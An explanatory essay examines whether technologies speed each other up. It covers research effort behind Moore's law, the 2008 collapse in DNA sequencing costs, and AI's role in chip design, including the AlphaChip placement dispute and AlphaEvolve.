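In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. According to the 2017 working-paper version, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. For companies that also made other products, they used patents to estimate the share of their research spending that went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired, so that higher pay would not count as more research.

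By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Other ways of choosing and weighting the spending give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, mostly because the company grew from a small base. In 1971 it accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending.

An 18-fold increase over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is unsurprising. It argues that because chips had become some 32 million times as dense since 1970, the next doubling would add vastly more transistors than the first, so there is no reason to expect it to take the same effort. This is a fair criticism of treating exponential growth as the default. But a feedback loop accelerates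 growth only if it makes each percentage gain easier, and each percentage gain in chip density became harder.

### Why growth stayed steady

Diminishing returns are a large part of the reason progress didn't accelerate, even though computers transformed chip design and chips transformed computers. In the model with two technologies, 14 per cent more research for each doubling corresponds to a beta of about 0.2, but this figure already includes the help that computers gave. Bloom and colleagues point out that ideas from other fields would appear in their data as higher research productivity, and the same is true of help from better computers. Without that help, productivity would have fallen even faster.

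The true beta must therefore be larger than 0.2, although the data aren't enough to tell by how much. Suppose that computers improve in step with chips. If the spillover from computers to chip research is 0.3, the true beta is about 0.5 and the loop strength is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. With a spillover of 0.8, beta is about 1 and the loop strength is 0.8. The loop strength stays below one however large the spillover is, because research effort had to keep growing to maintain the pace.

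Growing research budgets made up the difference. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level and the net beta of 0.2 had still applied, transistor counts would have risen by a factor of only about 1,000 by 2014, instead of about 3 million, and their growth would have slowed to around 9 per cent a year.

Much of the money presumably came from selling better chips, as part of an economic feedback loop. But if that loop had supplied all the growth in research, progress would have stayed so steady only if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops was almost exactly one. Outside growth in demand probably contributed as well. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the causation also ran the other way, with the rapid expansion of research using up the easier improvements sooner.

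A shared timetable could explain the steadiness without such a coincidence. A chipmaker gains little from a new printing machine if the matching materials and design software are two years away, so companies have reason to aim for the same dates. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition of the industry's roadmap. A presentation by Kahng (2002) describes this coordination as necessary for progress and mentions a tension between "requirement" and "prediction". If everyone treats a forecast as a requirement, their efforts can make it come true. The head of Intel's microprocessor division wanted to keep a two-year rhythm and believed that only new design tools would make it possible. Companies with such targets spend more when they fall behind and have less reason to do so when they are ahead.

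But a timetable cannot produce the improvements by itself. Transistor counts were already doubling regularly two decades before the industry's first formal roadmaps in the 1990s. The roadmap also did not prevent a slowdown. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that density has not doubled with each generation of manufacturing technology since 2008, partly because very fine patterns are hard to print.

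Manufacturing was also a bottleneck. Making transistors smaller depended on optics, materials and manufacturing equipment, and design software did little to help except through mask correction and similar simulations. At Intel, engineers usually automated a task once it had become too laborious to do by hand, so the software kept design from holding manufacturing back. Designing chips even faster would not have let factories fit more transistors on them.

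Diminishing returns and growing budgets best explain the overall pace, since the two almost offset each other in Bloom and colleagues' figures. The timetable helps explain why they balanced so evenly, but that explanation is harder to test because nobody knows how the industry would have developed without a timetable.

### Longer trends in information technology

Growth looks less steady over a longer period. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six series, which measure the storage, transmission and processing of information and the cost of each. Five go back to the nineteenth century, and all six include only record-setting performances. In every series, the researchers could reject a constant exponential rate, and doubling times had become shorter.

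They compared several curves that could describe this acceleration. One was hyperbolic, although the data were far too uncertain to predict when it would reach infinity. Another joined two exponentials with different growth rates. The two-part curve scored slightly better on five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to establish which curve fit best.

The two-part curve is consistent with Moore's law, since growth can be steady for decades after its rate changes. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, found a major break in the trend of computing speed around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical calculators. A hyperbolic curve would be more suggestive of a strong feedback loop, but growing research budgets could also produce one. Either way, computer-aided chip design can't have caused any acceleration before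 the 1960s.

Later events don't favour continued hyperbolic growth, which would have made doubling times shorter. Thompson and Spanuth describe a slowdown in which the doubling times of general-purpose processors became longer. This is only an indirect test, because Nagy and colleagues tracked the best machines of any kind, including supercomputers.

### Chip scaling today

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* concludes that the cost and energy advantages of making transistors smaller "have nearly stopped". The cost per transistor followed the trend predicted by Moore's law fairly closely from 2004 to 2012 and then began to level off. Chipmakers can still fit more transistors into a given area, for instance by building them upwards, but the extra manufacturing steps are expensive. The names of new chip generations, such as "3 nanometre", no longer refer to the size of anything on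 them.

Many companies now connect several smaller pieces of silicon, called *chiplets*, inside one package. They can make each piece with the most suitable process and use the newest, most expensive process only where it matters. This lowers the cost of a complex system, but it doesn't bring back the old pattern in which each generation offered twice the transistors for about the same price. A new generation of chips therefore no longer automatically makes the computers used to design the next one cheaper. According to the Stanford review, the only known way to keep getting more computation per dollar and per watt is to build specialized hardware, as companies now do for AI.

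## DNA sequencing and computing

Computers and chips improved each other at a steady pace for decades. DNA sequencing, which determines the order of the chemical units in DNA, came to depend on computers just as heavily, but its cost fell abruptly in 2008. Computers made large-scale sequencing possible, but cheaper sequencing, unlike better chips, has done almost nothing to speed up computers.

### Piecing a genome together

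DNA is a long chain of four chemical units called *bases*, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The human genome is about three billion bases long, and no machine can read it from end to end. Laboratories break many copies of the DNA into random pieces, and a machine turns each piece into a *read*, a string that may be only a hundred letters long. A computer then puts the reads in order, either by *assembly*, which joins reads that overlap, or by *alignment*, which matches each read to a similar, already assembled genome.

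The first fast sequencing methods barely needed computers. In 1973 Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam published a sequence of 24 bases that had taken them two years to work out. By about 1976, new chemical methods could decode hundreds of bases in an afternoon (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017, *DNA sequencing at 40*). In Frederick Sanger's version, an enzyme copied the DNA, and altered bases stopped the copying at random points. An electric field then pulled the fragments through a gel. Shorter fragments travelled faster, so their positions showed the order of the bases, which researchers read by eye from X-ray film.

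Longer sequences required software. In 1979 Rodger Staden proposed *shotgun sequencing*, in which researchers read random pieces of DNA and look for overlaps between them. Reading each base of a human genome six times on average takes 36 million reads of 500 bases, which form about 650 trillion pairs that might overlap. Assembly programs use shortcuts to avoid comparing every pair, but nobody could do the work by hand.

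Genomes also contain many nearly identical stretches, so two reads can match even if they come from different places. A program called phred estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong, which helped assembly software distinguish reading errors from real differences between repeats. Laboratories also read both ends of longer pieces, which gave the software the approximate distance between the two reads.

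By 2001, a few centres had production lines that read up to 10 million bases a day. Most of them worked on the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence the first human genome. Computers had taken over many decisions from people, although trained "finishers" still resolved some difficult regions by eye.

### Placing a billion short reads

In 2005, companies began to sell second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. The most successful design came from the British company Solexa. *Stepping stones in DNA sequencing* explains that the machine fixes the fragments to a flat surface and copies each one into a small cluster. It then washes dyed bases over the surface, with a different colour for each letter. A chemical block stops each strand from adding more than one base per cycle. A camera photographs all the clusters at once, and the machine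 removes the dye and the block before the next cycle.

The reads were short, at first only about 35 bases. Covering a human genome 30 times takes 900 million reads, even when each is 100 bases long. The classic alignment methods fill in a table with a row for every base in the read and a column for every base in the genome. For 900 million reads, the tables would have 2.7 × 10²⁰ cells in total. A processor that filled a billion cells a second would need more than 8,000 years.

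*The real cost of sequencing* (Muir, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how newer programs avoid most of this work. Some build an index of short words and the places where they occur. They look up a few letters of a read in the index and compare the rest of the read only at the places listed. This is much faster, but it can miss the best match.

Two widely used programs, BWA and Bowtie, rely on the *Burrows–Wheeler transform*, a way of rearranging text that computer scientists first developed for compressing files. For the sequence GATTACA, the program sorts all the endings alphabetically (A, ACA, ATTACA, CA and so on) and stores the letter before each one. To find TTA, it works backwards from the last letter. Three endings begin with A, and the letters before them are C, T and G, so TA occurs once. The letter before TA is another T, so TTA also occurs once.

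An exact search for a read of 100 bases takes about 100 such steps, however long the genome is. Allowing for reading errors and genetic differences takes more steps, because the program has to try alternatives. Building the index is slow, but the program has to do it only once for each reference genome.

### The break in 2008

From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) gives the full series.

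| Period | Cost per human-sized genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2008 | $7.15 million to $343,000 | 2.7 months |
| October 2008 to January 2012 | $343,000 to $7,666 | 7 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 to $562 | 2.7 years |

Until 2007, the cost of DNA sequencing fell slightly faster than the pace of Moore's law, which would have halved it every two years. Then it fell 21-fold in twelve months, a drop that would have taken about seven years at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' definition, this was a discontinuity of about six years, which is too small for the group to record.

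Other reasonable choices give larger discontinuities. The cost of raw sequence fell 104-fold in the same twelve months, which makes the discontinuity ten years. The cost per genome fell less because NHGRI assumed that short reads had to cover the genome 30 times, but the older, longer reads only six times.

The size of the discontinuity also depends on the baseline's starting date. The cost per genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, around the time NHGRI stopped counting technology and software development, so part of that fall may reflect a change in accounting. From April 2004 to October 2007, costs halved only every 2.3 years. With this slower trend as the baseline, the discontinuity is about 9 years for the cost per genome and 14 years for raw sequence.

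The burst continued for several years, and by April 2012 the cost per genome was about 12 years ahead of the 2001–2007 trend. Progress was then slower than before the break, and by 2022 the lead had shrunk to under eight years. In a blog post, Quackenbush (2011) assumed that costs would keep falling by a third every quarter and projected $94 per genome by April 2014. NHGRI's figure for that month was $4,920.

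### What the cost figures leave out

NHGRI counts what it calls production costs, including labour, chemicals, overheads, a share of the price of the sequencing machines and the first processing of the data. It leaves out computing equipment, the development of new software and almost all later analysis, including assembly and alignment.

Because of these omissions, the figures mainly measure the price of producing reads and are a poor guide to how much computing helped. The published cost would stay the same if a better program halved the cost of assembling a genome, or if analysis became so expensive that laboratories couldn't use all their data.

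The product being priced also changed in 2008. The October 2005 estimate of $13.8 million was for a genome of about the same quality as the Human Genome Project's 2001 draft. Since January 2008, the estimates have been for a genome sequenced by aligning reads to an existing human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that the "$1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". Assembling a genome without a reference requires more or longer reads and costs more.

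### Why costs fell so fast

The new chemistry and imaging were the main cause of the fall in sequencing costs. They allowed one batch of chemicals and one camera to be used for millions of fragments, whereas the older machines needed a separate reaction for each. The cost of raw sequence, which does not depend on a reference genome or alignment software, fell sharply as soon as NHGRI began basing its figures on the new machines. *The effect of next-generation sequencing technology on complex trait research* identifies an earlier burst of progress, from 1970 to 1977, followed by 28 years of gradual improvement. New chemistry also caused that earlier burst, when people could still read the results by eye.

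The cost of the cheapest available sequencing method probably started to fall earlier and less steeply than the NHGRI record shows. Second-generation machines had been on sale since 2005, but the institute did not include them in its cost figures until January 2008.

The new machines would have been far less useful without a reference genome. Sundquist, Ronaghi and colleagues (2007) warned in *Whole-Genome Sequencing and Assembly with High-Throughput, Short-Read Technologies* that the standard shotgun method could not assemble animal or plant genomes from short reads. But laboratories could compare short reads with the Human Genome Project's sequence to look for differences between people. Earlier sequencing thus made later sequencing cheaper, and computers contributed indirectly by having assembled the reference genome.

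Cheap computing was necessary for the collapse in DNA sequencing costs but cannot explain its timing. Trombetti, Bonnal and colleagues (2007) calculated in *Data handling strategies for high throughput pyrosequencers* that AMD's processors became 71 per cent faster each year between 2000 and 2003 but only 21 per cent faster between 2003 and 2005, so computers were improving more slowly just before the collapse. The alignment programs BWA and Bowtie came too late to explain it, since their developers published them in 2009. Chips did help, because the new sequencing machines used sensitive electronic cameras and needed computers to turn the pictures into letters.

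The historian Joseph November argues in *More than Moore's Mores* (2018) that NHGRI's chart of sequencing overtaking Moore's law glosses over how much Moore's law itself contributed to faster sequencing. The chart presents two connected technologies as if they were competitors.

Public money also helped. In 2004, NHGRI began a grant programme that aimed to make sequencing 100 times cheaper in five years and another 100 times cheaper in the next five. Schloss, who led the programme and so is not a neutral judge, reports in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that it contributed to versions of virtually all the second- and third-generation methods now on the market. According to NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*, the first awards came in October 2004. By then, Solexa had outlined its chemistry, and the first second-generation machine was only a year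 from sale. The programme came too late to have started this work, though it could have sped it up.

Competition may explain part of the later slowdown. Several companies competed after 2005, but by the early 2010s Solexa's method, now owned by the American company Illumina, dominated the market. Shendure and colleagues observe that progress and competition have slowed since 2012. It is hard to tell whether one caused the other, because the easiest improvements may also have run out. Costs dropped again in 2015, from $4,211 in April to $1,363 in July, when centres began to use Illumina's HiSeq X Ten. Its chemistry was largely unchanged, and most of the gain came from running many machines in parallel.

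### Data outgrew the computers

Alignment software improved quickly, but sequencing improved much faster. Muir and colleagues tested alignment programs from different periods on a million simulated reads and found that running times had fallen roughly in line with Moore's law over 40 years, which they attribute to a series of better algorithms. They did not compare the programs' accuracy in this test.

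Between October 2007 and January 2012, the cost of raw sequence fell about 4,400-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, computing would have become a little over four times cheaper. If software had improved by the same factor, the two gains together would have made aligning a given amount of sequence about 19 times cheaper. A laboratory with a constant sequencing budget would then have had to spend more than 200 times as much on computing to align all its data.

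Few laboratories had that much money. Trombetti and colleagues bought an early second-generation sequencer, and the first step of an analysis took two hours on their own computers. Splitting the work across the European Data Grid, a network of shared computing centres, cut the time to 24 minutes. For ten data sets at once, the time fell from 20 hours to 80 minutes.

As sequencing became cheaper, finishing became the bottleneck in producing complete bacterial genomes. In the mid-2000s, a complete genome could cost up to $50,000, split about equally between producing a draft and closing its gaps. *Insights from 20 years of bacterial genome sequencing* (Land, Hauser and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2015 the raw data for a draft could cost less than a dollar, and finishing could account for over 95 per cent of the total. At that share, free sequencing would have reduced the cost of a finished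 genome by less than 5 per cent. Most researchers responded by publishing drafts without closing the gaps.

Muir and colleagues expected analysis to take a growing share of research budgets. The cost per genome of a sequencing machine falls the more a laboratory uses it, but a laboratory that rents computers pays for every extra hour of processing. They warned that producing ever more data would become "futile" if researchers could not process it. Getting scientific results from reads depended more and more on computing, even though lower prices for the reads depended on chemistry.

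### Did sequencing speed up computing?

Sequencing created demand for computers, but much less than businesses and consumers did. Laboratories mostly used machines and networks that companies and governments had built for other purposes, and there is little evidence that the laboratories' purchases affected how quickly chips improved.

Sequencing had a clearer effect on specialized software. Researchers on the Human Microbiome Project, which studied the microbes that live in and on people, commissioned a faster version of the search program BLAST because the existing one would have taken too long. This was a small feedback loop, in which more sequence data led to better software and the software made more data usable. However, DNA alignment software does not help engineers design processors.

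AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more impressive result of cheap sequencing. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and genes determine their order, so sequencing DNA also reveals the sequences of enormous numbers of proteins. The version that DeepMind published in 2021 was trained on about 170,000 protein structures determined by experiment. To predict a new structure, it also searches databases for related sequences from other species. If two positions in a protein tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

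DeepMind found that AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. Cheap sequencing was therefore important to its success, but so were experimentally determined protein structures and progress in machine learning. Other protein models learn mainly from sequences.

AlphaFold is an example of sequencing helping AI in biology rather than AI or computing in general. Predicting a protein's shape does not make AI chips faster or language models easier to train. Sequence data gave AI developers a valuable problem to work on, and some of their methods may be useful elsewhere, but any wider benefit is hard to measure and probably small.

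Data storage could become a more direct way for sequencing to improve computing. *DNA storage* reviews attempts to encode computer files in artificial DNA, which a sequencing machine would later read back. Cheaper sequencing would then make data storage cheaper. But making the DNA remains expensive, and ordinary computers don't use this kind of storage.

Advances in computing helped DNA sequencing a lot, at least with assembly and alignment, but advances in sequencing seem to have done almost nothing for computing. The two technologies therefore did not form a strong feedback loop, although they were closely connected.

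### AI and the price of a genome in 2026

A narrower loop may be forming between sequencing and the AI systems that interpret its signals. In *nanopore sequencing*, a strand of DNA passes through a tiny hole in a protein and changes an electric current. Several neighbouring bases affect the current at once, which makes the signal hard to translate into letters. Since about 2016 the British company Oxford Nanopore has used neural networks for this translation, known as *base calling*. The networks learn from the signals of DNA whose sequence is known. A better network can make an existing machine more accurate, and can correct old results if the laboratory has kept the original signals.

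The American company PacBio uses AI slightly later in the process. Its machines read the same molecule several times, and DeepConsensus, a neural network developed with Google, combines the results and corrects errors. According to Traders Union's *AI powers deep genomics gains*, PacBio improved this software in 2026 with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write and test variations of a program.

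It is less clear how much AI has reduced costs. BriefGlance's *PacBio Cuts HiFi Genome Costs Below $300 with SPRQ-Nx Chemistry Launch* (2026) gives a price of $345 per genome, or under $300 for large customers. The same launch introduced new chemistry and reusable sequencing chips. Reusing these expensive chips lowers costs directly, whereas the gains PacBio reports for DeepConsensus are in accuracy and processing speed.

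AI could also help design the proteins inside sequencing machines. Solexa's method needed a modified copying enzyme, and nanopore machines need carefully engineered pores. Protein models trained on sequence data might produce better versions of both, which would create a feedback loop between sequencing and AI. So far there is little public evidence that an AI-designed enzyme has made sequencing cheaper.

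No official figures show whether the pace has changed recently. In November 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* still relied on the NHGRI series that ended in 2022. More recent prices come from companies. In February 2026, Element Biosciences announced VITARI, a $689,000 machine that the company says can sequence a genome for $100, with deliveries planned for the second half of the year. Future Timeline (2026) points out that larger systems already offered that price, including one that weighs about 3.7 tonnes. VITARI's main advantage is that it fits on a laboratory bench.

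These prices are not directly comparable with NHGRI's $562, which includes labour, overheads and part of the cost of the machines. If Element's $100 covers only chemicals and other supplies, a laboratory that sequenced 1,000 genomes a year and spread the cost of the machine over three years would have to add $230 per genome.

Patients pay more than any of these figures because they also need the result interpreted. In May 2026, the American company Human Longevity began offering clinical-grade genome sequencing with AI interpretation for $599. LabCritics' *Human Longevity Drops a $599 Clinical-Grade Genome* describes the offer as a bet that sequencing costs are no longer the bottleneck in genomic medicine.

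## Machine learning and AI chips

Machine learning contributes to the development of the chips it relies on, whereas DNA sequencing did almost nothing for the computers it relied on. Faster chips made modern AI possible, AI companies have become enormous buyers of chips, and engineers now use AI to design parts of new ones. The money in this coupled loop is easy to see, but AI's effect on the quality of the chips has mostly not been measured, and it is small where it has been.

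### Graphics processors and AlexNet

A video game must calculate the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second. These calculations are simple and mostly independent of one another, so a *graphics processor*, or GPU, has hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. The same hardware suits neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, because they learn by multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at once.

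At first, researchers had to write their calculations as graphics operations to run them on GPUs. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, released CUDA, which let people write ordinary programs for them. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook on computer architecture, uses CUDA to show that specialized hardware succeeds only when programmers have good tools for it. In 2009, a Stanford team trained neural networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary dual-core processor.

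In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards. Training its 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. If an ordinary processor had been 70 times slower, a single training run would have taken about a year, and the team could hardly have tried different designs. The photographs also mattered, because earlier researchers had no labelled collection of that size.

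Gamers had paid for these chips. AI research was far too small a market to influence what Nvidia built, so it benefited from gaming chips without affecting their development, much as the builders of steam engines benefited from techniques for boring cannons.

### Chips built for AI

In 2013 Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search based on neural networks for three minutes a day, the company's data centres would need to double their computing capacity. Google therefore designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it running in data centres by 2015. The chip had a grid of 65,536 multipliers that passed numbers directly to their neighbours, which reduced the need to access memory, a slow and energy-intensive step. Google reported that the TPU ran trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the time.

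Nvidia added similar circuits to its GPUs in 2017. Each of these *tensor cores* multiplied two four-by-four tables of numbers in a single step. Chipmakers also made use of AI researchers' discovery that neural networks still work well with less precise numbers. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, so more fit on a chip.

Rahman estimates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that AI chips' speed grows by 36 per cent a year for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Tensor cores and less precise number formats brought further gains. This specialization helps explain why AI chips' performance for the price kept improving after the cost of a transistor stopped falling. It has helped memory less. AI chips need a lot of memory, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports only a modest improvement in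 its cost per bit.

### Better chips and more chips

AI developers can get more computing power by buying better chips or more chips. A technological feedback loop would show up in better chips, whereas developers could buy more chips simply because their budgets grew. *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, gives figures that can be used to separate the effects of better chips and more chips.

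| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | Since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power used to train frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | Not stated | 3.5-fold |

Dividing the yearly growth in computing power sold (a factor of 2.5) by the yearly improvement in price-performance (a factor of 1.49) gives 1.68, so spending on AI chips must have grown by about 68 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance accounts for 44 per cent of the growth in computing power sold, and higher spending for the other 56 per cent. This split is rough because the two growth rates cover periods that don't match exactly.

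Growth in price-performance varies a lot from year to year. In 2023 the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold, but price-performance was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, so almost all of the 2023 growth came from buying more chips. Price-performance then roughly doubled as most spending shifted to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

Growth in the largest training runs depends even more on spending. If their computing power grows fivefold a year and their cost grows 3.5-fold, cheaper computation contributes a factor of only about 1.43, and spending accounts for 78 per cent of the growth.

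Even the improvement in price-performance is only partly due to better engineering, because prices include the seller's profit. A company that designs its own chips can get more computation per dollar just by avoiding Nvidia's high margins.

### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

In *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 post on Google's research blog, Goldie and Mirhoseini proposed using AI in chip design because chips took years to design, which forced engineers to guess what AI programs would need by the time the chips were ready. Their method, later named AlphaChip, handles one step of the design, called *macro placement*.

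A chip contains large ready-made blocks, or *macros*, many of which hold memory, and a far greater number of tiny *standard cells* that carry out simple logic. One public test design, a processor called BlackParrot, has 220 macros and about 700,000 to 800,000 standard cells. Badly placed macros lengthen the wires between them, which slows the chip down and wastes energy. There are too many possible arrangements to try them all.

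AlphaChip uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The software first divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. A neural network then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. When all the macros are in place, an older method positions the clusters by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.

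The network gets its score only at this point. Routing every wire would take too long, so the program calculates a *proxy cost*, which combines estimates of wire length, how densely the parts are packed and how crowded the wiring will be. A lower cost means a higher reward. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that the network needs many attempts to learn from so little feedback, and proposes working out a better scoring rule from layouts by human experts.

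The network can also train on other blocks before it starts on a new one, which Google calls pre-training. On a small open-source processor called Ariane, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to come close to the result a pre-trained one reached in six.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021) that their method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. They tested it on five blocks of a TPU. An earlier version of the work, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reports that the human layouts it used for comparison took several weeks of repeated adjustment.

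Other chip designers doubted the result. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, objects that the six-hour figure excludes practice on 20 other blocks, and that five blocks are too few when some measurements are noisy. Google's paper reported better signal timing, although the proxy cost doesn't include timing. It also gave little information about how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. Markov also considers the coarse grid a handicap. On one older public test design, a layout restricted to the grid needed 60 per cent more wire than an unrestricted one.

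A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt AlphaChip and compared it with older methods. In the group's first tests, AlphaChip did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, the trial-and-error method that Intel used for the 386. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the group had skipped the pre-training, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped the training too early. They also said the group's test chips relied on outdated manufacturing technology.

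The San Diego group repeated the work to answer these serious objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, later revised), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from the pre-trained network that Google had released, ran about ten times as many collecting processes as before, trained for twice as long as recommended and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. On Google's public example, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's reference run, so they had probably set AlphaChip up correctly. Simulated annealing scored better than both.

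The table compares the methods' results on a 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot. Lower numbers are better in every column. The timing shortfall is the sum of how late signals arrive across the chip.

| Layout method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
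| RePlAce, academic software | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence, commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

On this design, the human layout had the worst proxy cost but the best timing. AlphaChip was good at lowering the proxy cost, but that did not make a better chip. In seven of nine combinations of design and technology, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip, though AlphaChip had better timing in six of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

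Google's best evidence for AlphaChip comes from tests that outsiders can't repeat. In May 2020 its engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not risk a multibillion-dollar chip programme to defend a research paper. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

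Each side also questioned the other's conduct. Markov's article repeated a former Google employee's allegations of fraud. According to Goldie and colleagues, the employee had told a company investigator that there was no evidence for the suspicion. They also complain that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose that he had co-written one of the two critical studies his article reviewed. *Nature* investigated the original paper and let it stand, publishing an addendum in September 2024. The publisher of Markov's article has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

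Whether AlphaChip beats other layout methods on Google's own chips is still an open question, because Google has not released those designs. On public designs, the evidence favours the critics. No independent group has published a replication that confirms the original claims, and Google has not published results on the standard public tests. Patrick Madden, another researcher in the field, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run those tests and astonish everyone. The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much worse the chips would have been with the best alternative method, and Google's use of the layouts shows only that they were good enough to manufacture.

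### AlphaEvolve and faster software

In May 2025, Google announced AlphaEvolve, the system that PacBio later used to improve its sequencing software. The system writes versions of a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best become starting points for the next round. Google tried it on chips and the software that runs on them.

AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, removing some unnecessary bits. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and planned to use it in an upcoming TPU. Google did not say how much space or energy this saved. It disclosed that its conventional design software had found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

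The gains in software were easier to measure. AlphaEvolve made one *kernel* (a short program that performs one basic operation on a chip) 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. It made another kernel, for a step called attention, up to 32.5 per cent faster. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

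The difference between 23 per cent and 1 per cent illustrates a bottleneck. If speeding up the kernel by 23 per cent cut total training time by only 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

One per cent is also small for an industry in which price-performance grows by 49 per cent a year, or 1 per cent about every nine days. But Google could use the new software kernels immediately, whereas a better circuit has to wait for the next chip.

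### Design tools already in use

Synopsys and Cadence dominate the market for chip design software, and both sell AI tools that adjust the software's many settings. Without these tools, an engineer might run a layout program dozens of times with different settings. The AI tool instead chooses the settings for each run based on earlier results.

*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) collects results from named customers. Samsung used Synopsys's tool with its 2-nanometre process and reported 12 per cent more performance, 25 per cent less power and 5 per cent less area. MediaTek used Cadence's tool and reduced area by 5 per cent and power by 6 per cent. At Renesas, one engineer did in 10 days what had taken several people months to do. The number of chip projects using Cadence's tool rose from 180 to more than 1,000 in two years.

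These projects are real, but the suppliers have an incentive to publicize their best cases. Many customers find that the tool merely does no worse than manual adjustment. The tools also rely mainly on reinforcement learning and statistical search, so their success is weak evidence about language models.

AI hardware can help manufacture chips even when it isn't running AI. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the calculations for correcting masks from ordinary processors to GPUs. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, 500 GPU servers can replace 40,000 conventional ones, and a mask that once took two weeks to process is ready overnight. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, uses cuLitho in production.

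### Language models that write chip designs

A language model can help at an earlier stage by writing the code that logic synthesis turns into a circuit. An *agent*, a language model that uses other software to carry out a task, writes this code, runs it in a simulator, reads the error messages and corrects the code. It can then pass the code to conventional layout software and try to fix whatever turns out too slow or too large.

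Scores on tests of this skill depend heavily on how realistic the tasks are. In 2025 Mark Ren, who leads chip design research at Nvidia, compared two tests. AI systems passed more than 70 per cent of VerilogEval, whose problems need fewer than 100 lines of code, but only 10 to 40 per cent of a test closer to professional work. In autumn 2026 Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released a harder test. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6 per cent.

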